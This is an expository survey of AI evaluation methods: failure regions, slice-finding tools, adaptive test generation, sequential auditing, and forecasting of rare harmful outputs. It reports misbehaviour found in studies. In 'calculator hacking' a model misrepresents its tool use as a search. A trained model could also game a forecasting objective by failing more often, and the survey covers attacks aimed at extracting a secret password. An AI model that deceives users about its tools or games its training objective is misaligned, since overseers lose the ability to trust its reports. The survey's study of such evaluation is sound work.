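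Registration also lets readers see how far a final paper departs from its plan. Li and colleagues registered their audit in April 2026 and later dropped a planned check by human judges. As their plan specified for that case, they renamed their measure from "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew the claims about construct validity that depended on the human check. After they found the fault in the toxicity scorer, they declared the whole study exploratory.

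A fixed plan can lock in mistakes. If Apple's researchers had registered the impossible puzzles and kept strictly to the plan, they would have had to count those puzzles as failures. A plan should therefore allow dated corrections, with results reported both before and after each one. Publishing the questions in advance would let them leak into training data, so testers can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the file and later use it to prove that they haven't altered it.

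The hardest part to fix in advance is elicitation. A prompt written for last year's models may work poorly on new ones, and a plan that forbids changing it favours whoever expects the model to fail. It is better to register the amount of effort than the exact prompt, for example two weeks of improving the prompt on practice puzzles followed by a single run on the real ones. That takes time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are out.

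## What a failure region is and how one is found

Even a test with a faultless protocol usually produces an average, which can be accurate and still hide a group of inputs on which the model does badly. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly overall but only 40% of those in a group that makes up 5% of its use. It gets 92.6% of the rest right, since $0.05 \times 40 + 0.95 \times 92.6 \approx 90$. If its developers raised accuracy on the weak group to 92.6% as well, the average would rise by only 2.6 points. That is within the margin of error on a benchmark the size of GPQA, so the average might not show either the weakness or its repair.

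### Defining a region

Zhou and colleagues define such a group formally. Let $X$ be an input drawn from the model's normal use, $Y$ the score of the model's answer, and $S$ a set of inputs. Then $S$ is a failure region if

$$\mu(S) \geq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad V(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X \in S] < q,$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the share of inputs that fall in $S$ and $V(S)$ is the model's average score on them. The tester chooses the minimum frequency $\varepsilon$ and the threshold $q$. In the Swahili example, $\varepsilon$ was 2% and $q$ was 70%.

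A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem will make many individual errors, but it has no failure region at a threshold of 70%.

Zhou and colleagues call the set $S$ a "failure mode", but that phrase more often means a kind of error or its cause, such as misreading number words. A region can contain several failure modes, each of which can also occur in other regions. For example, the model might misread some Swahili problems and answer others in the wrong units. Users need to know the region to avoid relying on the model there, and developers also need to know the modes to fix them.

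If a model solves only 60% of problems of every kind, the set of all problems meets the definition of a failure region, but this doesn't help anyone find a particular weakness. Some researchers therefore use a relative threshold, under which a region must score well below the rest of the data. A uniformly poor model then has no failure region. A relative threshold suits a developer looking for a specific fault, and an absolute one suits a customer deciding whether the model is good enough.

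### Three hard cases

The formula allows $S$ to be any set of inputs, including the set of everything the model gets wrong. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question and is wrong about 10% of questions, the questions it gets wrong form a set with a frequency of 10% and a score of zero. Almost every imperfect model then has a failure region, and the term gives no information beyond the error rate. Such a set also can't be used for prediction, because nobody can tell whether a new question belongs to it without checking the model's answer.

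To avoid this, a tester should require a rule that decides membership without looking at the model's answer, and should test the region on inputs that weren't used to choose the rule. "Problems in Swahili" is such a rule, but "Problems 7, 23 and 61" isn't, because it doesn't determine which new problems belong. Someone could study those three problems and come up with "problems that mention a pulley or a Tuesday". That rule does apply to new problems, but the model has to be tested on them to show whether the rule picks out a weakness.

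Another hard case is a region that no one can describe in words. Software might group images by numerical similarity, and a model might fail on one group even though people can't see what its images have in common. If the software can sort new images into the group, it seems reasonable to count the group as a region. Testers can measure the model's score on new members, and developers can send them to a person instead of the model. But developers can't easily warn a doctor about the region or decide what extra training data to collect.

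The definition works worst for failures that are rare but grave. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about a drug overdose, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice in every such conversation. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, these conversations are too rare to count as a failure region, although at a million conversations a day there would be 100 of them. Lowering $\varepsilon$ for every subject would also admit a huge number of trivial sets. It is better to treat overdose conversations as a separate population and look for regions within it. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, the claim to test is that the chatbot *never* fails in this way.

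### Publishing results item by item

Outsiders can look for failure regions only if they can see more than the average score. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. It also describes an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet missed several cancers that all six had detected.

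Burnell and colleagues propose that researchers publish a system's result on every test item, along with the item's labels and other known features. They also want benchmarks that vary important features systematically, and reports that break scores down by those features. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Releasing the data takes work that brings little reward, and many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems. Burnell and colleagues warn that small slices of data can show patterns due to chance, so researchers should name the important features in advance where they can.

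Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that evaluators still rarely share item-level data and routinely discard it after calculating averages. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Some of these responses came from projects that already published detailed results, such as the benchmark collection HELM, which Burnell and colleagues had praised. Some individual teams now release their item-level data too. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), for instance, includes every response from the three models it tested, so others can recalculate the scores or compare later versions of Jev.

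Publishing the items themselves risks contaminating future tests. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, keeps its live items secret and releases only examples that were never part of the test, about ten to twenty grammar items per language. A benchmark like this could still publish its score on each hidden item, labeled by language and sentence type. Outsiders could then look for failure regions defined by those labels, but they couldn't find a weakness that the labels don't capture.

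### From hand-written tests to automatic search

Early methods depended on people to think of possible weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which begins with a list of abilities a language task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. For each ability, the tester writes sentence templates, and software fills in the blanks to produce many test cases. Some cases have a known right answer, while others come in pairs that should get the same answer, such as two versions of a message to an airline that differ only in the destination. The output is a failure rate for each test. Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed on 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor."

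A high failure rate on templates doesn't establish a failure region, because real users may rarely write such sentences. After the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on film reviews, it failed on 74% of sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Yet it was right about 91.5% of real review sentences that contained a negation. The templates exposed a weakness, but its frequency in reviews could be far below any sensible $\varepsilon$.

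Software can search for failure regions if the data come with labelled features. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool called Slice Finder that does this. It takes a table of labelled examples and the model's loss on each one. Loss is a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The tool first groups examples that share one feature, such as being married, and compares each group's average loss with that of the rest of the data. It reports groups where the difference is large and statistically significant. It then divides the remaining groups by a second feature, and continues until it has found as many groups as the user requested. It puts large groups with short descriptions first.

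Chung and colleagues tried it on a model that used 30,000 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The top result was a group of 14,065 married people, whose average loss was 0.58 standard deviations higher. This could be a fault in the model, but married people's incomes may be harder to predict from census data. A group of 94 people with one particular capital gain had a larger difference, 0.87, but ranked lower because it had so few people.

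Images rarely have such convenient labels. Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often made mistakes on patients without a drain, including people with an untreated collapsed lung. Someone searching the hospital's records for this region might find no column showing who had a drain.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *Domino* by grouping errors in a learned representation. Their method, also called Domino, starts with a trained classifier and a set of labelled inputs.

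1. A second neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar numbers. It does the same for written phrases.
2. Software groups inputs that have similar embeddings, true labels and predictions, so that errors of the same kind tend to end up together.
3. For each group, the software picks the phrase with the closest embedding as a description.

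The output is a set of groups with a description of each. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak group in advance. Domino found 36% of these groups, and earlier methods found at most 23%, so a search that finds no weak groups is poor evidence that a model has none.

### People and models that write new cases

Searching existing data can't find weaknesses on inputs the data don't contain. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool in which a person and a language model take turns writing new cases. The person supplies a few tests on a topic, and the language model writes many similar ones. The tool runs them on the model being tested and lists the most likely failures first. The person keeps the valid tests and sorts them into subtopics, and the language model uses these tests as examples for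 its next batch. The output is a tree of topics with the failing tests in each.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. They found many in topics where the same Microsoft product had error rates of only 0% to 4% on CheckList's own tests. The product classed "I really liked this place" as positive, for example, but "I really like this place" as neutral. A good result on hand-written tests is therefore weak evidence that a topic contains no failure region. But AdaTest directs its search towards failures, so the number found doesn't show how often the model fails in normal use.

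*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model for most of the person's work. Its only inputs are the model being tested and some starting questions, which can come from an existing benchmark.

1. It collects questions that the tested model gets wrong.
2. It chooses whether to look for a new topic or to write a variation on an earlier question.
3. A language model with web search and a programming tool writes the new question and works out the correct answer. A language model then grades the tested model's response.
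4. After 100 attempts per benchmark, software groups failures in which both the question and the error are similar.
5. For each group, a language model compares typical and borderline failures with similar questions that the tested model got right, and writes a description of the failure mode.

In step 2, the system picks the earlier question $v$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

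Here $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of follow-ups to $v$ that the model got wrong, $N(v)$ is the total number of follow-ups to $v$, $N(u)$ is the same count for the question that $v$ came from, and $\beta$ sets how much the search favours less explored questions. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $N(u)$ is 20. A question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores about 1.15, while one with a single failure in two scores about 1.72. The system picks the second question because it has tried fewer follow-ups to that question.

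GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, got 75% of the generated questions wrong, and its failures formed 16 clusters. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got 29% wrong, and its failures formed five clusters, one of which concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the failures of newer models are increasingly concentrated in specialised subjects.

The system looks for questions that the model will get wrong, so the 29% is not an error rate for normal use. The number of clusters depends partly on the search, since GPT-5.2 had ten clusters in separate runs with questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from Llama 3.3. Between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no cluster in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this share. Human reviewers judged only 93.6% of the reference answers to be correct. If that rate held for GPT-5.2's questions,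 faulty reference answers could account for up to about a fifth of its recorded errors.

More fundamentally, the clusters contain only failures, so they suggest where a region might be but don't give $V(S)$ or $\mu(S)$. $V(S)$ also depends on how many similar questions the model gets right. Few people ask a chatbot about hyperfine splitting, so that cluster may be a real failure mode but too rare to count as a failure region for most users.

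Testers are now also applying adaptive methods to agents. *AdaT²* (2026) generates tests for customer-service agents in airlines, retail, telecoms and banking. It counts how many explicit boundaries the tests cover and records which sides of each they test. If an airline allowed free cancellation for 24 hours, for example, one test might ask to cancel after 23 hours and another after 25. In the evaluation, researchers also plant faults in some agents so they can measure how many the tests miss, as with Domino's known weak groups.

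### Describing what a search finds

A group of failures is of little use to most people until someone can say what the failures have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could do this correctly. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photos and described where they thought an object-detection model did badly. The groups came from Domino, a similar method called PlaneSpot, or a random selection of the model's errors. The researchers then collected other photos that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

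| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

A description could fit a group well and still be wrong. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods deliberately select errors. If a model fails on a few photos of broccoli on pizza, a method might group those photos and leave out the many on which the model succeeds. The group would show an obvious pattern, but the model might have no particular trouble with pizza.

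The study was small, and its object detector was far simpler than a modern language model, but the same problem could affect any method that groups failures, including ProbeLLM. Human raters judged ProbeLLM's descriptions to be faithful, specific and useful. However, a description can fit the failures perfectly and still not predict how the model will do on new questions, so it is only a hypothesis about a region until someone tests it on new cases.

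### Searches led by theory and searches led by data

Some searches start from a predicted weakness, such as the trouble McCoy's group expected language models to have with unlikely text. The abilities listed in CheckList or an airline's written policy can also suggest where to look. The tester describes the region before seeing any failures, so there is less risk of drawing it around errors that happened by chance. The tester can also write cases that are missing from the available data.

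These searches miss weaknesses that nobody has thought of. When Ribeiro's group ran a five-hour CheckList session with the Microsoft team behind a heavily tested product, the team found many unknown bugs, some in abilities it had never considered testing. Even people who choose the right topic may write the wrong test cases. AdaTest, for example, later found failures in topics that CheckList had already covered. A theory can also lead testers to a weakness that hardly ever matters in practice.

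Data-driven searches can find patterns no one would have predicted, but they depend on what the data contain. In a sample of 2,000 conversations, a region that makes up 5% of use should appear about 100 times, and one that makes up 0.1% about twice. Slice Finder can't find a region that depends on an unlabelled feature, and Domino will work poorly if its embedding doesn't separate the weak group from the rest. Both also rely on correct labels. If the labellers made the same mistake as the model, the search will count those errors as successes.

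Zhou and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Experts can direct a small number of tests to likely trouble spots, but they will miss failures in Swahili if they never think to test it, however many tests they run. A suitable data-led method, such as drawing cases at random and fitting a model of where the scores are low, will eventually find a failure region if one exists.

Random sampling can take a long time to find a small region, though. Suppose a tester can ask 200 questions, chooses 150 on the advice of experts and draws the other 50 at random. The random questions have a 92% chance of including at least one from a region that makes up 5% of use, but only a 39% chance for a region that makes up 1%. A single wrong answer would look like any other error, so the tester would need more questions of the same kind to find out whether it belonged to a failure region.

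## Checking that a failure region is real

A tester who searches enough groups of inputs will find some that look like failure regions by chance. Suppose a system is 90% accurate on every kind of input, and the tester tries 20 cases from each of 100 groups. Each group has a 4.3% chance of showing five or more errors, so the system will appear to be at most 75% accurate on about four of them. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the general rule that if each of $m$ independent groups has a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. In this example, that chance is about 99%.

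Selection also exaggerates real weaknesses. If a group's true accuracy is 70%, the searches that flag it will measure its accuracy as about 66% on average, because the group isn't flagged when it scores well by chance.

### Testing on fresh cases

The simple remedy is to write down the rule that defines the group, draw new cases that fit the rule, and count only the errors on those. If the tester draws 20 new cases from each of the four suspicious groups and again looks for at least five errors, there is an 84% chance that none will reach five. The check requires 80 more cases and will miss some real failure regions. A region with a true accuracy of 70% has a 76% chance of showing at least five errors in each round, so only a 58% chance of doing so in both.

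False alarms build up again if the tester checks many groups in the second round. *SubROC* (2025) describes a search for groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly. To limit false alarms, it uses one part of the data to search and another to test, and corrects for the number of groups tested. Such corrections make real failures easier to miss.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) reports a pattern that shrank on fresh cases. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and calculates how much a model's error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples to estimate how large a difference can arise by chance. A property that stands out must also show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction,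 on examples held back from the search.

Repantis and colleagues tried a version of this on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions from LongBench v2, a public benchmark of questions about long documents. Of 34 properties, 20 showed a difference of at least 10 points in the search data, but only one stood out from the differences found with shuffled labels. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with a high density of named things, but on the held-back questions the difference was only 5 points. They say this is consistent with selection having exaggerated the effect, though the true difference may not be zero.

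JANUS did confirm a weakness that researchers had built into a set of 160 questions about linked tables. The model got 65% wrong when a key step took three lookups, and 7.5% when it took one. But with samples this small, the procedure misses most moderate weaknesses. In simulations, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A difference had to reach roughly 36 to 47 points, depending on the set-up, to be confirmed 80% of the time. A standard statistical test with a correction for multiple comparisons identified the same properties, so the protection comes more from the fixed list and the fresh cases than from the shuffled labels.

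### Two hypotheses in one audit

Holding back fresh cases is hard when an expert has to grade every answer and the audit has only a few dozen cases. The auditor wants to follow up a suspicious error at once and stop when the evidence is clear, but ordinary significance tests don't allow either. Zhou and colleagues designed a test that allows both.

Their audit proceeds one case at a time. The auditor picks a group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of normal use, draws a case from it at random, grades the model's answer, and uses all the results so far to pick the next group. The audit tests two null hypotheses:

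- The *model's null* is that the model has no failure region, so every group of at least that size has an average score of at least $q$.
- The *auditor's null* is that this auditor's search will find a failure region. More exactly, from some point no later than the $m$-th case, every group the auditor picks has an average score below $q$. The number $m$ is the auditor's budget.

Rejecting the model's null hypothesis means the model has a failure region, while rejecting the auditor's means the model has passed this particular audit.

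### Betting against the model

Zhou and colleagues treat the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each case, at odds that would be fair if the model's accuracy were exactly $q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 and the auditor is looking for groups where the accuracy is only 0.5. Each result multiplies the auditor's money by the probability of that result at an accuracy of 0.5, divided by its probability at 0.8. An error therefore multiplies the money by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, and a correct answer by $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. After $t$ cases the auditor has

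$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)},$$

where $Y_k$ is the $k$-th result, $p(Y_k; \gamma)$ is its probability if the accuracy is $\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the gap between the two accuracies, here 0.3.

If the accuracy on a group is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 0.625 = 1$, so the auditor breaks even on average. At 90%, the average multiplier is about 0.81, so the auditor loses money on average. When the model's null is true, every group is at least 80% accurate, so no method of picking groups or choosing when to stop gives an expected profit. A running total with this property is called an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore reject the model's null as soon as the dollar has grown to 20 dollars.

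Six errors in ten cases give $2.5^6 \times 0.625^4 \approx 37$, which is enough. Five errors give only about 9, which isn't enough, but the auditor can test more cases, and an error on the next one would raise the value to about 23.

This flexibility means the auditor needs stronger evidence to reject a given accuracy. If the auditor had fixed the sample at ten cases in advance, five errors would have been enough to reject an accuracy of 80% with an ordinary test, since a model that accurate makes five or more errors in ten cases only 3.3% of the time.

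The auditor can also lose by guessing the failure rate badly. A group with 70% accuracy falls short of the standard, but an auditor who bets that its accuracy is 50% tends to lose money over many cases unless the true accuracy is below about 66%. In an improved version, the auditor re-estimates the failure rate from earlier results before each bet.

An auditor may also lose most of the dollar before finding a weak group. If the first 20 answers are all correct, the dollar shrinks to less than a hundredth of a cent and would have to grow about 240,000-fold to reach $20. Zhou and colleagues therefore also try dividing the dollar among bets that start at different times. If the auditor reserves two cents for a bet that starts at case 21, that bet needs to grow only 1,000-fold to reach $20.

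Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that some failure region exists but doesn't identify it. An auditor who won money on chemistry questions and then on Swahili questions can't attribute all the winnings to either group. The auditor still needs fresh cases to identify the region, unless they chose one group at the start and stayed with it.

The guarantee also requires the auditor to draw cases at random from each group as it occurs in normal use, not to write, for example, the hardest chemistry question imaginable. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a person or a language model invents the cases, the audit may detect a region rarer than $\varepsilon$.

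### What a pass means

To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets in the opposite direction from the $m$-th case onwards. If $q$ is 0.8 and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.95, each correct answer multiplies the money by about 1.19 and each error multiplies it by 0.25. If the auditor starts with one dollar, 18 correct answers in a row would bring the total to at least 20 dollars, and the model would pass.

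Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do much better by declaring a pass earlier. Two audits can have the same choices and results up to case $m-1$, even though in one the auditor is about to find a failure region and in the other the auditor never will. No test can distinguish them at that point, so a test that wrongly passes the model at most 5% of the time can grant an early pass at most 5% of the time, even when the auditor would never find a failure region.

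The auditor can run both tests at once and keep the overall risk of a wrong rejection at 5% without a correction. The two null hypotheses can't both be true, because no search will find a failure region in a model that has none.

However, the two nulls can both be false when a failure region exists and the search misses it. Another of the theorems shows that if the search is certain to end up on failing groups whenever a failure region exists, then, as the budget grows without limit, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no failure region. A data-led search that starts from random sampling can meet this condition, but a list of an expert's favourite questions may not.

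Real audits have limited budgets, so a pass is formally evidence only that, at some point after the budget ran out, the auditor was still testing a group on which the model does well enough.

### Two trials of the method

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on questions from GPQA, a graduate science benchmark. They simulated the right and wrong answers, so they knew where the faults were. In the faulty versions, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, against a threshold of 85%. An automated auditor, which wasn't given the subject of any question, turned each question into an embedding. After every result, it retrained a group of small neural networks to predict where the model would fail. It could use up to 250 cases, with a budget $m$ of 40.

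The test detected faults most often when it both re-estimated the failure rate and divided the stake among starting times. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could reject the model's null hypothesis after as few as 15 to 25 cases. Less adaptive auditors, including one that sampled evenly from known groups of questions, often passed faulty models. Their verdicts were formally correct, because the models had passed those particular audits, but a pass could easily be mistaken for proof of robustness. No method reported a fault in a model that had none.

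Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, while the minimum frequency in the experiment was 5%. The trial is therefore better evidence that the method can find a large weak area than that it can find one near that minimum.

The second trial used a real system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had already annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The automated auditor wasn't given the agreement rates, but it learned to sample the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's agreement rate and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84).

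The 11 categories were selected for their low measured agreement, and a few may really be above the threshold. With 81 notes, mental health's agreement rate of 79%, for example, has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Each category also makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum, so no single category qualifies as a failure region. The two worst categories together are large enough and have an average agreement of 63%, so a failure region almost certainly exists.

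### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so rare that an audit of a few hundred cases will probably miss them. After $n$ trials with no observed failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, as with the coding assistant's deletions. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness also matters in AI audits, because if a grader notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

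The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for patients of different ages. If a million conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is three in a million. If only 200 of those conversations were in Swahili, the upper limit for Swahili is 1.5%.

AI developers can run very large tests by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off conversations with an older model after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. OpenAI used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and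 later measured that rate in the same way on real traffic.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

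Williams and colleagues note that even a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Searching directly for severe failures doesn't solve this problem because, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, it doesn't show how likely those failures are in normal use.

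### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from a test with no failures. A model's answers vary, so a query that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one if asked 10,000 times. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They can measure it by repeated sampling or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the model's probabilities. Some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and they can extrapolate the pattern among the highest to a larger number of queries.

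The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed, where $n$ is the number of queries expected after release.

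On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. $-\log_{10} p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The method is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

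Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That fell to 72% across a wider range of test sizes, including tests with only 100 queries. The average error across that range was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

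Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model will violate this assumption. The largest test of the worst-query forecast also had only 90,000 queries, while a popular product may receive billions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar forecast with a much shorter extrapolation, using 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the risk from the rest.

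### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine why the forecast of Jones and colleagues can go wrong. The line may bend beyond the tested range, or users may send a rare kind of query that the test set doesn't contain. In the second case, the line describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

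A better forecasting formula may not help, because results on common queries may reveal little about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of queries at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and train the model to make that forecast more accurate.

A model could satisfy this objective by failing more often to match a pessimistic forecast. In one run without a safeguard, the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any change that would directly raise a query's risk.

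In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. Training that only reduced the risk of a leak cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

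The risk measure covered only the first token, so the password model might have learned to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer replies from larger models trained the same way. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

All the trained models were small, with at most eight billion weights. The method also needs examples of the rare queries for training, so it does not protect against kinds of query that nobody has thought of or collected. For now, the results are better evidence that training can make a known weakness predictable than that developers can forecast a leading model's worst behaviour.

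### What to record about a region

Once fresh cases have confirmed a region, the tester should write down enough for someone else to check it. Most of the material for the example below comes from *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, for which Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one version was valid and the other contained a value or assumption that made the situation impossible, such as a load greater than the beam could carry. The table shows how a record for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 might look.

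| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Problems from five families in mechanics in which one stated value or assumption makes the situation impossible |
| Rate, with interval | The model rejected 7 of 30 impossible problems (23%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 41%). It solved 25 of the 30 valid versions. |
| Protocol | No warning about flaws, no tools, a 45-minute limit, and the first scored reply counts. Each reply must report "solved" or "cannot solve". |
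| Model version | Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic served it on 29–30 September 2026 |
| Suspected cause | The answer format doesn't let the model report that a problem is flawed. |
| Test of the cause | Replace "cannot solve" with "flawed" and ask for the type of flaw and a reason. The model then rejected 30 of 30, compared with 9 of 30 in new runs with the old format. |

The valid versions rule out the explanation that the model can't do this kind of mechanics. The test of the cause is less conclusive, because the new format changed the label and also asked for a type of flaw and a reason. Opus 4.8 had mentioned the flaw in only 8 of the 23 problems it missed, so the new format may have prompted it to check the problem as well as giving it a way to report what it found. In the new runs, the model also solved fewer valid problems with the new format (19) than with the old one (24), so a test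 of a repair should include cases outside the failure region.

The boundary may need revision as more results come in. For three newer models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, a record with all five families inside its boundary would be too broad. They missed only 12 impossible problems between them, eight of them from a single family. In that family, a gauge reading contradicts the rest of the problem, and a solver can get a sensible answer by ignoring the gauge. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model described the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the warning, but software that read only the status would miss it.

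The example is missing an important entry for how often the region occurs in normal use. Yang and Wang's problems don't show how often engineers give a model an impossible problem. The weakness is real, but until someone measures that frequency, nobody can say whether it meets a minimum frequency $\varepsilon$.

### Why a record expires

Yang and Wang also found that a measured rate can change quickly. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs. In a new run about a day after the first collection, it rejected only 12, although the prompts, model name and software were the same. They can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model behind that name or whether its results vary more than the first three runs suggested. In the first collection, Opus 5 seemed far better than Opus 4.8 at rejecting impossible problems, but in the new runs the difference was no longer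 statistically significant.

A failure region found in one model can disappear in a newer one. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compares how models of different ages handle the same kind of user conversations. The failure rate was 41.7% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and less than 10% for newer models. Two types of failure, including giving users more than they had asked for, made up a larger share of the newer models' hidden failures, but even these may have become less common overall.

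New models can also fail where old ones succeeded. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search tool whose developers had refined their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. A developer who rechecked only the known failure regions would have missed these new failures, because the old model had passed those tests.

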